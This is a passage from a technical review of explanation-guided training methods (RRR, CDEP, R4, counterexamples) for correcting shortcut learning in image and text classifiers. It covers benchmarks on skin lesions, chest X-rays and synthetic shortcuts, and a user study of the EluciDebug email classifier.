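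Friedrich and colleagues computed the score for every network with three explainers, which shows whether an improvement depends on the explainer used in training. On the digits, RRR lowered the score from 23.1% to 0.0% under input gradients, the explainer in its own loss. The score fell from 38.7% to 13.3% under GradCAM and from 59.8% to 32.1% under LIME. RRR with GradCAM in its loss scored lower under GradCAM (1.5%) than under input gradients (11.9%). They call this overfitting to the explainer. The scores also fell under the other explainers, however, so the penalties changed more than one kind of explanation map.

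On the skin images, RRR with GradCAM reduced the GradCAM score for the patches from 35.2% to 0.9%, but accuracy without patches stayed at 88.4%. The same networks still had a score of 34.7% under LIME. Counterexamples barely changed any of the three scores. Friedrich and colleagues take the lower scores as evidence that correction works even where accuracy doesn't improve. The scores didn't always fall, though. After CDEP, for example, the LIME score on skin images rose from 63.6% to 67.4%, contrary to their summary that the score falls for all methods on all datasets.

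GradCAM maps from a network corrected with RRR unexpectedly highlighted the dark corners of some skin images, which may be another shortcut. If so, removing the patches from the test set didn't remove every misleading cue, and correcting only the patches may not have prevented the network from using the corners. GradCAM also missed a shortcut on the digits, where one map from the uncorrected network didn't highlight the square, although the network clearly relied on it.

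### Partial, meaningless and scarce feedback

People don't mark every pixel correctly, so Friedrich and colleagues repeated the planted-square tests with worse feedback. Partial feedback covered half of the correct region. Arbitrary feedback marked a small rectangle at the top or bottom edge of the image, touching neither the square nor the object. Empty feedback marked nothing. Arbitrary and empty feedback contain no information about the shortcut, so a sound method should leave accuracy roughly unchanged in both cases. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training. The first number in each cell is for digits and the second is for clothing.

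| Method | Correct | Partial | Arbitrary | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | +20.0 / +29.4 | +6.7 / +3.4 | +0.3 / −1.2 | +0.2 / −0.4 |
| RRR | +19.9 / +31.1 | +19.6 / +24.2 | +3.3 / +1.4 | +1.0 / +1.3 |
| RRR with GradCAM | +18.5 / +20.3 | +9.5 / +12.4 | −4.2 / +7.9 | +1.8 / +0.5 |
| RBR | +20.2 / +29.3 | +17.2 / +16.0 | −22.1 / −37.3 | +1.5 / +1.4 |
| CDEP | +18.2 / +18.4 | +17.9 / +16.8 | +17.8 / +12.2 | +3.5 / +6.0 |
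| HINT (simpler version) | +17.7 / −0.1 | +17.7 / +21.0 | +4.1 / −3.2 | −0.4 / −2.3 |

CDEP's result is the most troubling. On the digits it gained 17.8 points from meaningless marks and 18.2 from correct ones, so almost none of its improvement depended on the marks being correct. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that CDEP fails their sanity check but don't identify the cause. They had set its λ to 1,000,000, and so heavy a penalty may restrain the network in general, wherever the marks are. If CDEP had been tested only with correct feedback, the feedback would have seemed responsible for the gain. Few studies of correction include a control with meaningless marks.

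By contrast, arbitrary marks lowered RBR's accuracy on the digits by 22 points on average, with a standard deviation of almost 40 points between runs. Friedrich and colleagues presume that training failed and left the model guessing.

Partial feedback was nearly as good as correct feedback in only some of the table's results, although the paper describes it as nearly as good for all methods. Counterexamples lost most of their benefit because randomising half of the square leaves the telltale shade in the other half of every copy, where the network can still use it. RRR with GradCAM lost about half of its benefit on the digits. Among the methods that passed the sanity check, RRR tolerated partial feedback best.

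HINT's results on clothing are hard to explain because it gained 21 points from half masks of the clothing but nothing from complete masks. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that rewarding the right region isn't enough to overcome the shortcut, but training with half masks used the same kind of reward and worked. The failure with complete masks may have more to do with the researchers' training setup than with rewards.

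In a further test, the methods received masks for only a random subset of the images. Every method became more accurate as the number of masks increased. RRR needed masks for only a few dozen of the 60,000 training images to overcome the squares, while counterexamples needed considerably more.

Most of these experiments applied the corrections from the start of training, but in practice people usually discover a shortcut after the model has learned it. Friedrich and colleagues tested this case by training networks normally for 50 passes through the data, until they relied heavily on the squares, and only then switching the corrections on. Four methods restored the accuracy, but CDEP and RBR didn't. With RRR, accuracy dropped sharply and then recovered, which the researchers attributed to a poorly tuned λ. A team repairing a working model this way would need to keep training after such a drop.

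### The worst group, instead of the average

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, found a gain on ISIC skin images. They divided each dataset into groups and reported the model's accuracy on its worst group and its average across groups. Accuracy by group is better than overall accuracy for detecting shortcuts, because a shortcut can help a model on most images while making it fail on a minority.

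With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst group of skin images was 51.7%. RRR raised it to 63.0% but lowered average accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%. The researchers' own method, R4, did better on both measures. RRR penalises the gradient in the marked region only at the training image. R4 penalises the largest gradient found across that image and nearby versions of it, in which the marked pixels have changed slightly. This addresses the weakness between training points that Heo and colleagues found. A version of R4 that samples the nearby images at random reached 78.2% on the worst group and 87.3% on average.

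The effect went in the same direction on the other datasets, but the best method varied. On digits with planted squares, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.4% to 85.4% with RRR and to 94.7% with a version of R4 that computes an upper bound on the gradient. On film reviews with a planted shortcut, it rose from 0.1% to 64.7% with RRR and to 83.0% with a version of R4 that searches for the worst nearby input, though the RRR result varied by about 20 points between runs. On photographs of plants, the random version of R4, which had done best on skin images, averaged 67.2%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training. The feedback again came from ready-made masks, so these results apply to explanation-guided learning rather than to a loop with a person in it.

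Ghitu and colleagues also reduced the number of masks, but their results conflict with those of Friedrich and colleagues. On the digits, RRR deteriorated quickly as the number of masks fell, while the upper-bound version of R4 held up as long as some masks remained. The difference may be due to weight decay, which RRR relies on to smooth the network between training points. Ghitu and colleagues reduced weight decay along with the number of masks to separate its effect from that of the penalty. A few dozen corrections may therefore be enough for RRR only when something else in the training, such as weight decay, also helps. They also conclude that the quality of the masks matters more than their number.

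Gains can be much smaller, even on planted shortcuts. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested several kinds of shortcut, including backgrounds and cues spread over the whole image. Altering the training images raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points, and explanation penalties raised it by at most 1.6.

### Bias in photographs and credit decisions

Social bias is harder to correct than a grey square because nobody can say exactly which pixels carry it. Satriani and colleagues trained a network to classify people as male or female using 1,830 photographs from the COCO image collection, half of men and half of women. One of the researchers labelled the photographs. COCO's outlines of the people stood in for a user's corrections, so everything outside the outline counted as irrelevant. In each round, a program selected five photographs for correction. The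 baseline, the same network without corrections, was 74.58% accurate.

Of 22 combinations of settings for counterexamples, RRR and the hybrid of the two, 20 had lower accuracy than the baseline, and the worst had 62.88%. The best reached 75.42%, or about two more photographs classified correctly than the baseline in a test set of 257. The attribution maps improved much more. In the uncorrected network, 74% of the attribution fell outside the person. One hybrid run reduced this to 49%, with an accuracy of 72.18%.

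Lower accuracy doesn't show that the corrections failed. The researchers split one collection of photographs at random into training and test sets, so a background that went with one gender in the training set probably did so in the test set too. A network that stops using such backgrounds will lose accuracy on this test even if it has improved in the intended way. The study also doesn't show that the corrected networks would do better on photographs from elsewhere.

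Satriani and colleagues also report fairer results because the mistakes were divided more evenly between women and men. Women made up 53.8% of the people misclassified by the uncorrected network and 52.0% after one of the counterexample runs. But that run also raised the total error rate from 25.4% to 33.9%, with more mistakes about both groups. Multiplying each group's share of the mistakes by the total error rate shows that misclassified women rose from 13.7% to 17.6% of all test photographs, and misclassified men from 11.7% to 16.3%.

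They also found that correcting photographs the network had classified correctly and with high confidence usually worked better than correcting those it was uncertain about. This would affect how a loop selects its examples. It is also consistent with the behavior of the skin-cancer network, which was very confident about the benign images with patches.

The feature that carries a bias is easier to identify in tabular data. Slany tested a version of CAIPI on a German credit dataset, where the unwanted cue was the applicant's gender. A program checked each explanation and, when gender had contributed to a biased decision, added counterexamples with the gender changed. After 100 rounds, accuracy on 300 unshifted test cases had risen from 73% to 76%, and the gap between men and women in the rate of unfavourable predictions had fallen from 8.9 to 4.5 percentage points. The study consisted of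 a single run, and the accuracy gain amounts to only nine cases. Still, it suggests that removing a biased cue needn't reduce accuracy when the cue has its own column and the model has other information to use.

### Human marks for X-rays, irises and faces

*Divisive Decisions* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) used data collected in advance from real people. Annotators had outlined the important regions of images, or eye trackers had recorded where people looked. The researchers trained ten networks with each method on each of three tasks: finding abnormalities in chest X-rays, detecting fake irises such as printed photographs or textured contact lenses, and detecting computer-generated faces.

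The study's baseline already used the human marks. It rewarded the network when the attribution map for the correct class matched the human map, much as HINT does. The new methods also used the map for the wrong class. One subtracted the wrong-class map from the correct-class map and compared the difference with the human marks. Another trained the network to make the wrong-class map the opposite of the correct-class map. The study compares ways of using human marks. It has no network trained without them, so it can't show how much the marks contributed.

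The results are in AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On chest X-rays, where training and test images were of the same kind, the baseline scored 0.866 and all three new methods scored about 0.01 lower. For irises, the researchers tested each model on a kind of fake left out of its training data. The best new method scored 0.790 and the baseline 0.786. This difference is much smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.09, although the new method scored higher on all seven kinds of fake.

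The clearest gain was on generated faces, where two of the three methods raised average AUROC from 0.602 to 0.651. Most of the test faces came from image generators that weren't in the training data, and results varied widely between generators. Subtracting the maps raised AUROC from 0.713 to 0.804 on faces from StyleGAN2, which was also in the training data, but lowered it from 0.376 to 0.348 on faces from StarGAN, where both scores were worse than guessing. New generators and new kinds of fake change the test data, but the researchers hadn't identified a particular shortcut whose effect they could measure.

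### Medical images with people in the loop

Slany, Ott and colleagues (2022), in *CAIPI in Practice*, ran the full correction loop on a real model. Their interface showed a user an image, the network's prediction and a LIME map, and let the user mark the region that should have determined the prediction. The network classified scans as chest or abdomen in one dataset and clothes as pullovers or T-shirts in another. It started with 100 labelled images and received one more in each of 100 rounds. Slany later reported that two people had made all 2,000 annotations, 400 of which were used only to evaluate the explanations. The correct labels came from the datasets.

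The counterexamples contained only the marked region, which a program resized, rotated and moved. The natural baseline is the same loop without counterexamples, which amounts to active learning. The table gives each run's highest accuracy, in per cent, on an ordinary, unshifted test set.

| Images | When the program added counterexamples | None | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body scans | Right label, wrong reason | 96.02 | 95.42 | 94.51 | 96.75 |
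| Body scans | Also after wrong labels | 96.83 | 97.48 | 96.92 | 97.52 |
| Clothing | Right label, wrong reason | 95.64 | 94.79 | 95.40 | 94.95 |
| Clothing | Also after wrong labels | 94.33 | 95.02 | 94.24 | 94.10 |

More counterexamples did not consistently improve the results. In the column with no counterexamples, the two runs on each dataset differ only in a setting that has no effect there, so the gap between them gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. That gap is 0.8 points for the scans and 1.3 points for clothing, and most of the differences within the rows are about that size. The overlap between the LIME maps and the human marks also showed no trend, staying between 40% and 45% for the scans.

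Slany and colleagues point out why Teso and Kersting got such a different result with the same algorithm. Teso and Kersting planted a shortcut and then randomised it in both the counterexamples and the test images. Slany and colleagues planted no shortcut, and active learning alone left little to improve. Their network did about as well after seeing 200 images as an identical one trained on 14,000 scans or 9,800 pictures of clothing. The runs without counterexamples achieved the same large saving in labels, so it can't be attributed to the explanation corrections. The altered copies may even have been unhelpful, since the objects in the test images were all roughly centred.

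In the thesis, Slany calls these results "discouraging" and tries more realistic counterexamples from a generative network. The task, telling handwritten ones from sevens, was again too easy for accuracy to improve, at 98.6% without counterexamples and 98.4% with them. An explanation map for a seven counted as correct if it highlighted the horizontal stroke and not the vertical one. With five counterexamples per correction, the share of correct maps rose from 0.3% to 8.4% for sevens but fell from 77.7% to 58.6% for ones. Slany thinks the network had been recognising ones and calling everything else a seven, and that the counterexamples made it a little more balanced.

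### The conditions behind the gains

Corrections produce large gains only when the model depends heavily on a shortcut and the shortcut fails in the test data. If the model depends little on the shortcut, as with the body scans, there is little to repair. If the shortcut still works in the test data, as in the gender study, a repair may not improve accuracy and may even lower it. Developers can check both conditions before collecting corrections by changing the suspected shortcut in some test images, as Nauta and colleagues did with the patches, and seeing whether accuracy falls.

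It must also be possible to remove the shortcut without removing the evidence. This can be done for a square in the corner or a column for gender, but not for clothing inside the outline of a person. Once the shortcut is gone, there must be another signal the model can learn, and no second shortcut it can easily use instead.

The feedback has to cover enough of the shortcut for the chosen method. A mask covering half the shortcut was nearly enough for RRR on the digits but of little use for counterexamples. A team also needs test images in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label, both to choose λ and to check the result. Without them, the team can judge the correction only by the maps, which improved on the skin images even though accuracy didn't.

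## Does a better explanation mean the model reasons better?

An explanation penalty is meant to change how a network makes predictions, but training may lower the penalty in other ways, some of which leave the shortcut in place.

A model can satisfy a penalty on its explanations and still rely on the feature it was penalized for using. Suppose a patch is black (shade s = 0) in every training image of class 0 and white (s = 1) in every image of class 1, and the model outputs 3s² − 2s³. The output is 0 for a black patch and 1 for a white one, so the model fits every label using only the patch. Its gradient with respect to the patch is 6s − 6s², which is zero at both shades. If a person marks the patch as irrelevant, the gradient penalty is therefore zero on every training image, and an input-gradient map shows no reliance on the patch, even though painting a white patch black would flip the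 prediction.

Something similar can happen with GradCAM, which builds its map from late feature maps, the coarse grids of values that a convolutional network computes shortly before it classifies an image. Each position in a grid can draw on a large area of the image. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes "spurious mapping", in which a network that trains on its own GradCAM maps learns to carry background information to the object's position in the grid. The map then highlights the object, although the information came from the background. This happened in earlier experiments on several tasks, including detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, but not in the paper's own dog-breed experiment.

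A network can also lower the penalty by becoming less sensitive to its entire input. Heo and colleagues trained networks on images with a digit in one half and a decoy that revealed the label in the other. With a gradient penalty, the typical gradient in the decoy half was nearly 3,000 times smaller than with their method of training on altered inputs. But the ratio of the decoy-half gradient to the digit-half gradient was five times larger than with their method. The penalty had suppressed much of the response to the digit as well as the response to the decoy.

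### A benchmark with three kinds of shortcut

Dembinsky and colleagues tested how often better maps and better behaviour go together. They pasted garments from Fashion-MNIST, at random sizes, angles and positions, onto pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network had to name the garment. Each dataset had 20,000 training images and one of three shortcuts:

- a coloured patch in the upper-left corner
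- a background that goes with the garment, so that coats, say, appear mostly on photographs of ships
- a colour cast, meaning a tint over the whole image

The shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the shifted test set, it matched in only 10%, the chance level for ten classes. A further dataset had no shortcut.

The researchers trained ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, from scratch. They also trained a vision transformer, a newer design that had already learned from a large collection of photographs. The correction for every image was the garment's exact outline, so this was explanation-guided learning with perfect feedback. The training objectives came from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), which developed them for models that answer questions about pictures.

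| Objective | What it adds to training |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | A copy of the image with only the garment, on a plain background, and the correct label |
| Uncertainty | A copy with the garment covered, and a penalty for confident predictions |
| Invariance | A penalty on attribution outside the garment |
| Alignment | A penalty on any mismatch between the map and the outline |

Dembinsky and colleagues tried four objectives, first each alone and then all together. Two of them, sufficiency and uncertainty, change the training images. The other two, invariance and alignment, penalize the model's explanations, which here are based on input gradients.

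The study's four measures included robustness, reliance and plausibility. Robustness was accuracy on the shifted test set. Reliance was accuracy on images showing only the garment, minus accuracy on images showing only the shortcut. Plausibility was mainly the share of attribution that fell on the garment, computed with six explainers.

The fourth measure was faithfulness. A program deleted pixels 5% at a time, once from most to least important according to the map and once in reverse. After each step it checked whether the network still made its original prediction. If the map is faithful, the prediction should change early when the most important pixels are deleted first and late when they are deleted last. The score adds up the differences between the two runs and gives the early steps much more weight. A difference at the tenth of the twenty steps counts about a sixth as much as one at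 the first.

### The maps improved more than the behaviour

Sufficiency produced the largest average gain in accuracy on the shifted test set, the 4.8 points mentioned earlier. The explanation penalties raised the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 points, but they raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

Attribution and accuracy points are different units, so comparing 14 with 1.6 proves little by itself. The comparison with sufficiency is stronger evidence, because every objective used the same outlines, and sufficiency improved accuracy the most but improved the maps only modestly.

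Dembinsky and colleagues explain the gap with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. If an ordinary network's map matches a person's outline, that is some evidence that the network used the object, but it is much weaker evidence if training rewarded the network for producing the match.

The results for the six explainers fit this account. Plausibility rose most clearly under input gradients, which the penalty used, and under the two explainers closest to them. These were SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image, and integrated gradients, which adds them up along a path from a blank image to the real one. Plausibility rose less, and less consistently, under LIME, SHAP and occlusion. SHAP estimates each region's contribution by hiding many combinations of regions, while occlusion covers one part of the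 image at a time and records how the output changes. The results for Friedrich and colleagues' networks had similarly depended on the explainer used in training.

One could object that the penalties were too weak to change the networks' behaviour. Their weight λ never exceeded 1, and the invariance penalty was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification loss. Dembinsky and colleagues reply that even small weights changed the maps and that larger ones added little. That answers the objection for the maps, but a stronger penalty might still have improved accuracy more. However, the researchers chose λ by accuracy on the shifted test set, so all the accuracy gains are best cases.

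The gains were also uneven. No objective helped noticeably on images without a shortcut, and weak shortcuts left little to correct. The sufficiency objective helped most with patches and with strongly correlated backgrounds, but it often lowered accuracy somewhat on ordinary test images, where the shortcut still worked. The uncertainty objective rarely helped. The benefits of the four objectives did not add up when all four were combined. The vision transformer showed the same pattern, with less room for improvement.

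None of the objectives stopped the network from relying on colour casts. Cutting an image down to the garment removes a patch or a background, but the garment still carries the tint, so the network can keep learning from it. The explanation penalties don't prevent this either, because they accept any attribution on the garment, whether the network used its shape or its colour. The red sports car example has the same difficulty. To correct a tint, a program would have to recolour the training images, which it could do only if someone had recognised that colour was the problem.

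### When accuracy and faithfulness move in opposite directions

The background shortcut at a correlation of 0.95 is the most puzzling case. About 19,000 of the 20,000 training images had the matching background. A network that recognised backgrounds perfectly and ignored garments would score about 95% on ordinary test images and 10% on shifted ones. For each training image, Sufficiency adds a copy with a plain background, where only the garment predicts the label.

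With this objective, ResNet18 became more accurate on the shifted test set. Its accuracy on garment-only images also rose relative to its accuracy on background-only images. Part of that rise may come from familiarity with the plain background, which the garment-only test images share with the training copies, but this concern doesn't apply to the shifted test set. The correction worked by both behavioural measures, yet measured faithfulness fell under all six explainers.

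One possible reason is that the researchers measured faithfulness on ordinary test images, in which the garment and background usually indicate the same answer. If the corrected network can use either one, deleting the garment pixels that a map ranks highest may not change the prediction, because the background is still there. The map then gets a poor score even though the garment mattered. If a network depends on a single patch, deleting that patch changes the prediction at once, so a map that highlights it scores well. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that an uncorrected network can have very faithful maps for this reason.

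A fall in faithfulness can also be a warning. With the patch at a correlation of 0.95 and all four objectives combined, accuracy, reliance and plausibility all improved while faithfulness fell. Dembinsky and colleagues think training had shifted the maps towards the garment more than it had shifted the network's decisions. If so, a user looking at those maps would overestimate how much the correction had achieved. The faithfulness score alone can't distinguish this case from the harmless one.

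### X-ray models that improved while their maps got worse

That benchmark used artificial images, but the same disagreement had already appeared on medical images. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) initially expected networks that generalise well to have saliency maps that highlight the right anatomy.

In an artificial task, a network had to tell images with one cross from images with two. The position of a small box indicated the correct answer during training but the wrong one in the test. Methods that moved the explanation maps away from the box also improved the network's predictions.

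They then trained ResNet18 networks to detect pneumonia in real chest X-rays. The X-ray beam can pass through the chest from front to back or from back to front, and the two views look different. In training, 90% of the pneumonia images came from one view, while in the test set 90% came from the other. Experts had drawn boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

Besides RRR, the researchers tried several ways of using these boxes. GradMask is a gradient penalty similar to RRR. ActDiff makes a copy of the image with the pixels outside the box shuffled and, without using a map, penalises the difference between the network's internal representations of the copy and the original. The adversarial method has the same goal but uses a second network trained to tell the two representations apart. The simplest method was to train only on the shuffled copies.

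The table gives averages over ten training runs. Overlap is the area shared by the box and the map's highest-ranked pixels, divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Training | AUROC, shifted views | Overlap, input gradients | Overlap, integrated gradients | AUROC, no view shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
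| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| RRR | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.20 on the shifted test set, much worse than guessing, because the view led it to the wrong answer. ActDiff raised AUROC to 0.68, although its maps moved further from the experts' boxes. GradMask had the best maps under input gradients, but its AUROC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. That was still a large improvement on 0.20, so GradMask had probably removed much of the network's dependence on the view without teaching it to recognise pneumonia.

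The overlaps were all low, and several of the differences between them were small compared with the variation between runs. The results are therefore better evidence that the maps were uninformative than that good maps are harmful. Either way, the maps were a poor guide to which network was better. RRR may also have had too little weight, since the researchers searched for λ between 0.0001 and 10, whereas Ross and colleagues had mostly used 1,000.

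On another task, detecting an enlarged heart, the shortcut was the hospital system that had supplied the image. ActDiff and GradMask improved both the maps and the predictions. But training on shuffled copies gave the highest AUROC, 0.77 compared with 0.70 for ordinary training, while slightly reducing the overlap under input gradients.

Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of the image. A change of view alters how the whole chest looks, including the lungs, much as a colour cast alters both the garment and its background. Networks can also learn a pattern inside the box and then respond to similar patterns outside it. The researchers caution that they used small samples, large shifts and only medical images.

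### Does plausibility count when the maps are faithful?

Ying and colleagues found that when maps were highly faithful, the more plausible ones accompanied more accurate predictions. They analysed four million predictions by models answering questions about computer-generated scenes, for which the relevant objects were known exactly. When a map was highly faithful, the answer was right about 90% of the time if the map was also as plausible as possible, and about 12.5% of the time if it was implausible. For unfaithful maps, plausibility had essentially no relationship with accuracy.

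This can help a user judge when a map is worth reading, but it doesn't show that making maps more plausible makes answers more accurate. Ying and colleagues say the relationship isn't necessarily causal, and a hard question could cause both an odd map and a wrong answer. Across models, average plausibility and accuracy had a correlation of only 0.14.

Their training results were mixed. On a test set with different proportions of question types, the ordinary model answered 36.8% of questions correctly. Alignment alone added 4.8 points, more than any other single objective, so an explanation penalty can be worth having. This result may differ from Dembinsky and colleagues' partly because these models received a list of objects from a separate detector instead of raw pixels. Sufficiency added 4.1 points but nearly halved the agreement between the maps and the human marks. More than half of the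 4.1-point gain also appeared when the program hid objects at random, without using any marks.

Combining all four objectives added 7.0 points, but the resulting maps agreed with the marks less than the ordinary model's maps did. When random marks replaced the real ones, the combined method scored 3.5 points below the ordinary model. The content of the marks therefore mattered, even though using them didn't make the maps more plausible. The random-mark test is important because Shrestha and colleagues had earlier found that random marks worked as well as human ones in some older methods for answering questions about pictures.

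### Targets from physics instead of from people

The problem may be the target. A person's outline shows where an object is, which may not be the evidence a good model would use. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (Talies, Breitbarth and Melching, 2025) took its target from physics. The network had to locate the tip of a crack in a metal sheet from measurements of how the surface had moved. An ordinary network tended to follow the path of the crack, where the measurements are often faulty. The researchers used a standard formula to calculate the stress around each crack tip, then trained the network so that its map from GradCAM++, a variant of GradCAM, matched the region of high stress.

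They trained ten networks with each of several targets. Two targets came from the stress field. One marked the high-stress region with ones and everything else with zeros, and the other faded gradually. For comparison, two misleading targets directed the maps to corners of the image. The table gives results on measurements from a very different specimen, and a faithfulness score based on deleting the pixels the map ranks highest. A lower faithfulness score is better.

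| Target | Reliability on the different specimen | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Stress region, ones and zeros | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Stress region, gradual | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Misleading, one corner | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Misleading, two corners, gradual | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The sharp stress target gave the best reliability, and both stress targets made the maps more faithful than they were before the guided phase of training. Both misleading targets made them less faithful, so a target's content can affect more than how the maps look. But the gradual target, based on the same physics, had the best faithfulness score and the worst reliability.

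The reliability measure is also weak. It is the share of measurements in which the network marks exactly one connected region, so it doesn't check whether the region is in the right place. The different specimen supplied only 102 unlabelled measurements, so the gain from 0.86 to 0.94 is about eight measurements. Both stress targets reduced the prediction error on labelled data resembling the training set, though Talies and colleagues used those same data to choose the point in training at which each network performed best. They acknowledge that few tasks have a formula that can supply such a target.

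### Constraining what the model does

Heo and colleagues avoid the proxy by training on altered inputs. On images of a digit beside a decoy, ordinary training gave 10.5% accuracy on the worst group. A gradient penalty raised this to 46.2%, and training on the most damaging changes found by a search raised it to 51.4%. They recommend combining the two methods when many features are irrelevant. The decoy filled half of each image, and the combination gave 95.8%.

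On ISIC skin images, the combined method raised worst-group accuracy from 55.9% to 67.5%, and the gradient penalty raised it to 60.2%. The penalty raised accuracy on benign images without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but it lowered the share of cancers detected from 79.6% to 63.2%. The combined method lowered that share to 70.4%. Some decline is expected, because the absence of a patch helps a network detect cancer in this collection, but a clinic would still need to know about it before using the corrected model.

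This approach uses a person's marks without needing the model's map to look right. It therefore supports collecting corrections, but weakens the case for training a model to make its map agree with them. It can't handle a shortcut that occupies the same pixels as the evidence, and it protects only against the kinds and sizes of change that the program tries.

Ghitu and colleagues show that explanations can still help if the penalty covers more than single points, as R4's does. If the gradient with respect to the patch is at most δ everywhere within a distance ε of an image, no change to the patch within that distance can alter the output by more than δ × ε, so limiting the explanation also limits the model's behaviour. In the model with output 3s² − 2s³, the gradient is zero at both training shades but reaches 1.5 halfway between them, so a penalty covering a wide enough range would detect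 the hidden reliance on the patch. On digits with planted squares, the version of R4 that computes such a limit reached 94.7% on the worst group, compared with 88.1% for Heo and colleagues' combined method. Switching RRR to a smoothed gradient without adding the wider limit left its result at about 85%.

The choice of explainer can matter just as much. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, penalised maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a prediction back through every layer to the input pixels. They trained networks to recognise three dog breeds in photographs where a square, triangle or circle in the background indicated the breed. They then tested the networks with the same shapes, with no shapes, and with shapes that indicated the wrong breed. The scores are average F1, which combines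 missed cases and false alarms, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Explainer in the penalty | Same shapes | No shapes | Misleading shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| GradCAM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Input gradients (RRR) | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| LRP | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With the GradCAM penalty, the network depended on the shapes almost as much as with no penalty. With the LRP penalty, the shapes made no difference, and the score was about the same as for an ordinary network trained without them (0.56). So a penalty on explanations can completely remove a shortcut, at least one that sits apart from the object, but a developer can't infer from an improved map that this has happened.

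### Tests that can tell the difference

A shifted test set is the most direct check, and it should include cases in which the shortcut points to the wrong answer. In Bassi and colleagues' experiment, RRR and LRP scored the same once the shapes were removed, so a test that only removed the shortcut would have made them look equally good. With misleading shapes, their scores differed by 0.25. For skin images, the equivalent case is a malignant lesion beside a coloured patch. The developer should choose λ on one shifted set and report results for each group separately on another.

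Images that show only the object or only the shortcut help to explain a result. If the correction worked, accuracy should stay high on the object alone and fall to chance on the shortcut alone. The fill around the object should differ from any used in training, or the test will favour methods such as sufficiency. These images can't replace the shifted test set. Across Ying and colleagues' models, accuracy on inputs with only the relevant objects correlated at 0.33 with accuracy on shifted data, while ordinary test accuracy correlated at 0.86. Adding their measures of right reasoning to ordinary accuracy didn't improve predictions of accuracy on shifted data.

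Any maps offered as evidence should come from an explainer that wasn't used in training, preferably one that works differently. If the model was trained with a gradient penalty, SmoothGrad isn't an independent check because it also relies on gradients. Occlusion is better because it covers parts of the image and measures how the network's output changes. If occlusion maps still highlight the patch after the gradient maps have stopped doing so, the developer has reason to suspect that the penalty changed the explanation more than the model.

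## What happens when real people do the correcting?

Most of the corrections described so far came from ready-made masks, which are always available and nearly always right. A person has to notice the fault, decide it is worth fixing and choose a remedy. A few studies have let people's own feedback change a working model. Depending on the study, people could change the words a classifier used, its training data, its rules, or the concepts behind a single prediction.

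### Editing the words in a classifier

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested the email sorter EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Its classifier sorted messages about hockey from messages about baseball, starting with five labelled examples of each. Everyone had 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible. The 37 people in the control group could label messages but saw no explanations. The other 40 could also see which words had led to each prediction, add or remove words, and change a word's importance by dragging a bar.

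EluciDebug used naive Bayes, a simple classifier that estimates how common each word is in each kind of message:

probability of a word in a class = (F + p) / (total of F + p over all words)

Here F is the number of times the word occurs in the labelled messages of that class. The number p, usually 1, adds imaginary occurrences so that an unseen word's probability stays above zero. Suppose the classifier uses ten words that together occur 90 times in the hockey messages. If "stanley" occurs twice, its probability is 3/100, or 3%. Dragging its bar up until its p is 8 raises this to 10/107, or about 9%. As the user labelled more messages, F would grow and weaken the edit's effect, much like the "feedback forgetting" that Slany later described. The program therefore increased p in step with F.

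People with the editing tools used them heavily. On average they added 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and changed a word's importance 18.3 times. They labelled only 47 messages each, compared with 182 in the control group, and three labelled none. Their classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.85, against 0.77 for the control group. Each action also raised F1 about twice as much, by 0.34 percentage points compared with 0.16. But an edit takes longer than a label. The editing group averaged about 108 actions in the half-hour and the control group 182, so the final scores are a fairer comparison than the gain per action.

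Even the final scores depend on a software limit. The control group's classifier could use only ten words at a time, which the program chose, while the editing group could add as many as they liked. When Kulesza and colleagues later retrained each person's classifier on all the words in the messages that person had labelled, the control group's average F1 rose to 0.94 and the editing group's to 0.87. The retraining ignored the word edits, so the editing group's classifiers did slightly better with a few dozen labels alone than they had with the edits and a shorter word list. Editing words looks most useful when labels are scarce or slow to produce, but people in this experiment had more than a thousand messages to choose from and could label one in about ten seconds.

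The editing group also understood the classifier better, scoring 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how it worked, compared with 10.4 for the control group. Most of the difference came from words with no obvious link to the topic, on which the editing group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the control group 2.8. However, only the editing group could see a chart of the classifier's important words during the test, so some of their advantage may come from reading the chart rather than from what they learned by correcting the classifier. Neither group understood that the number of messages in each folder also affected predictions.

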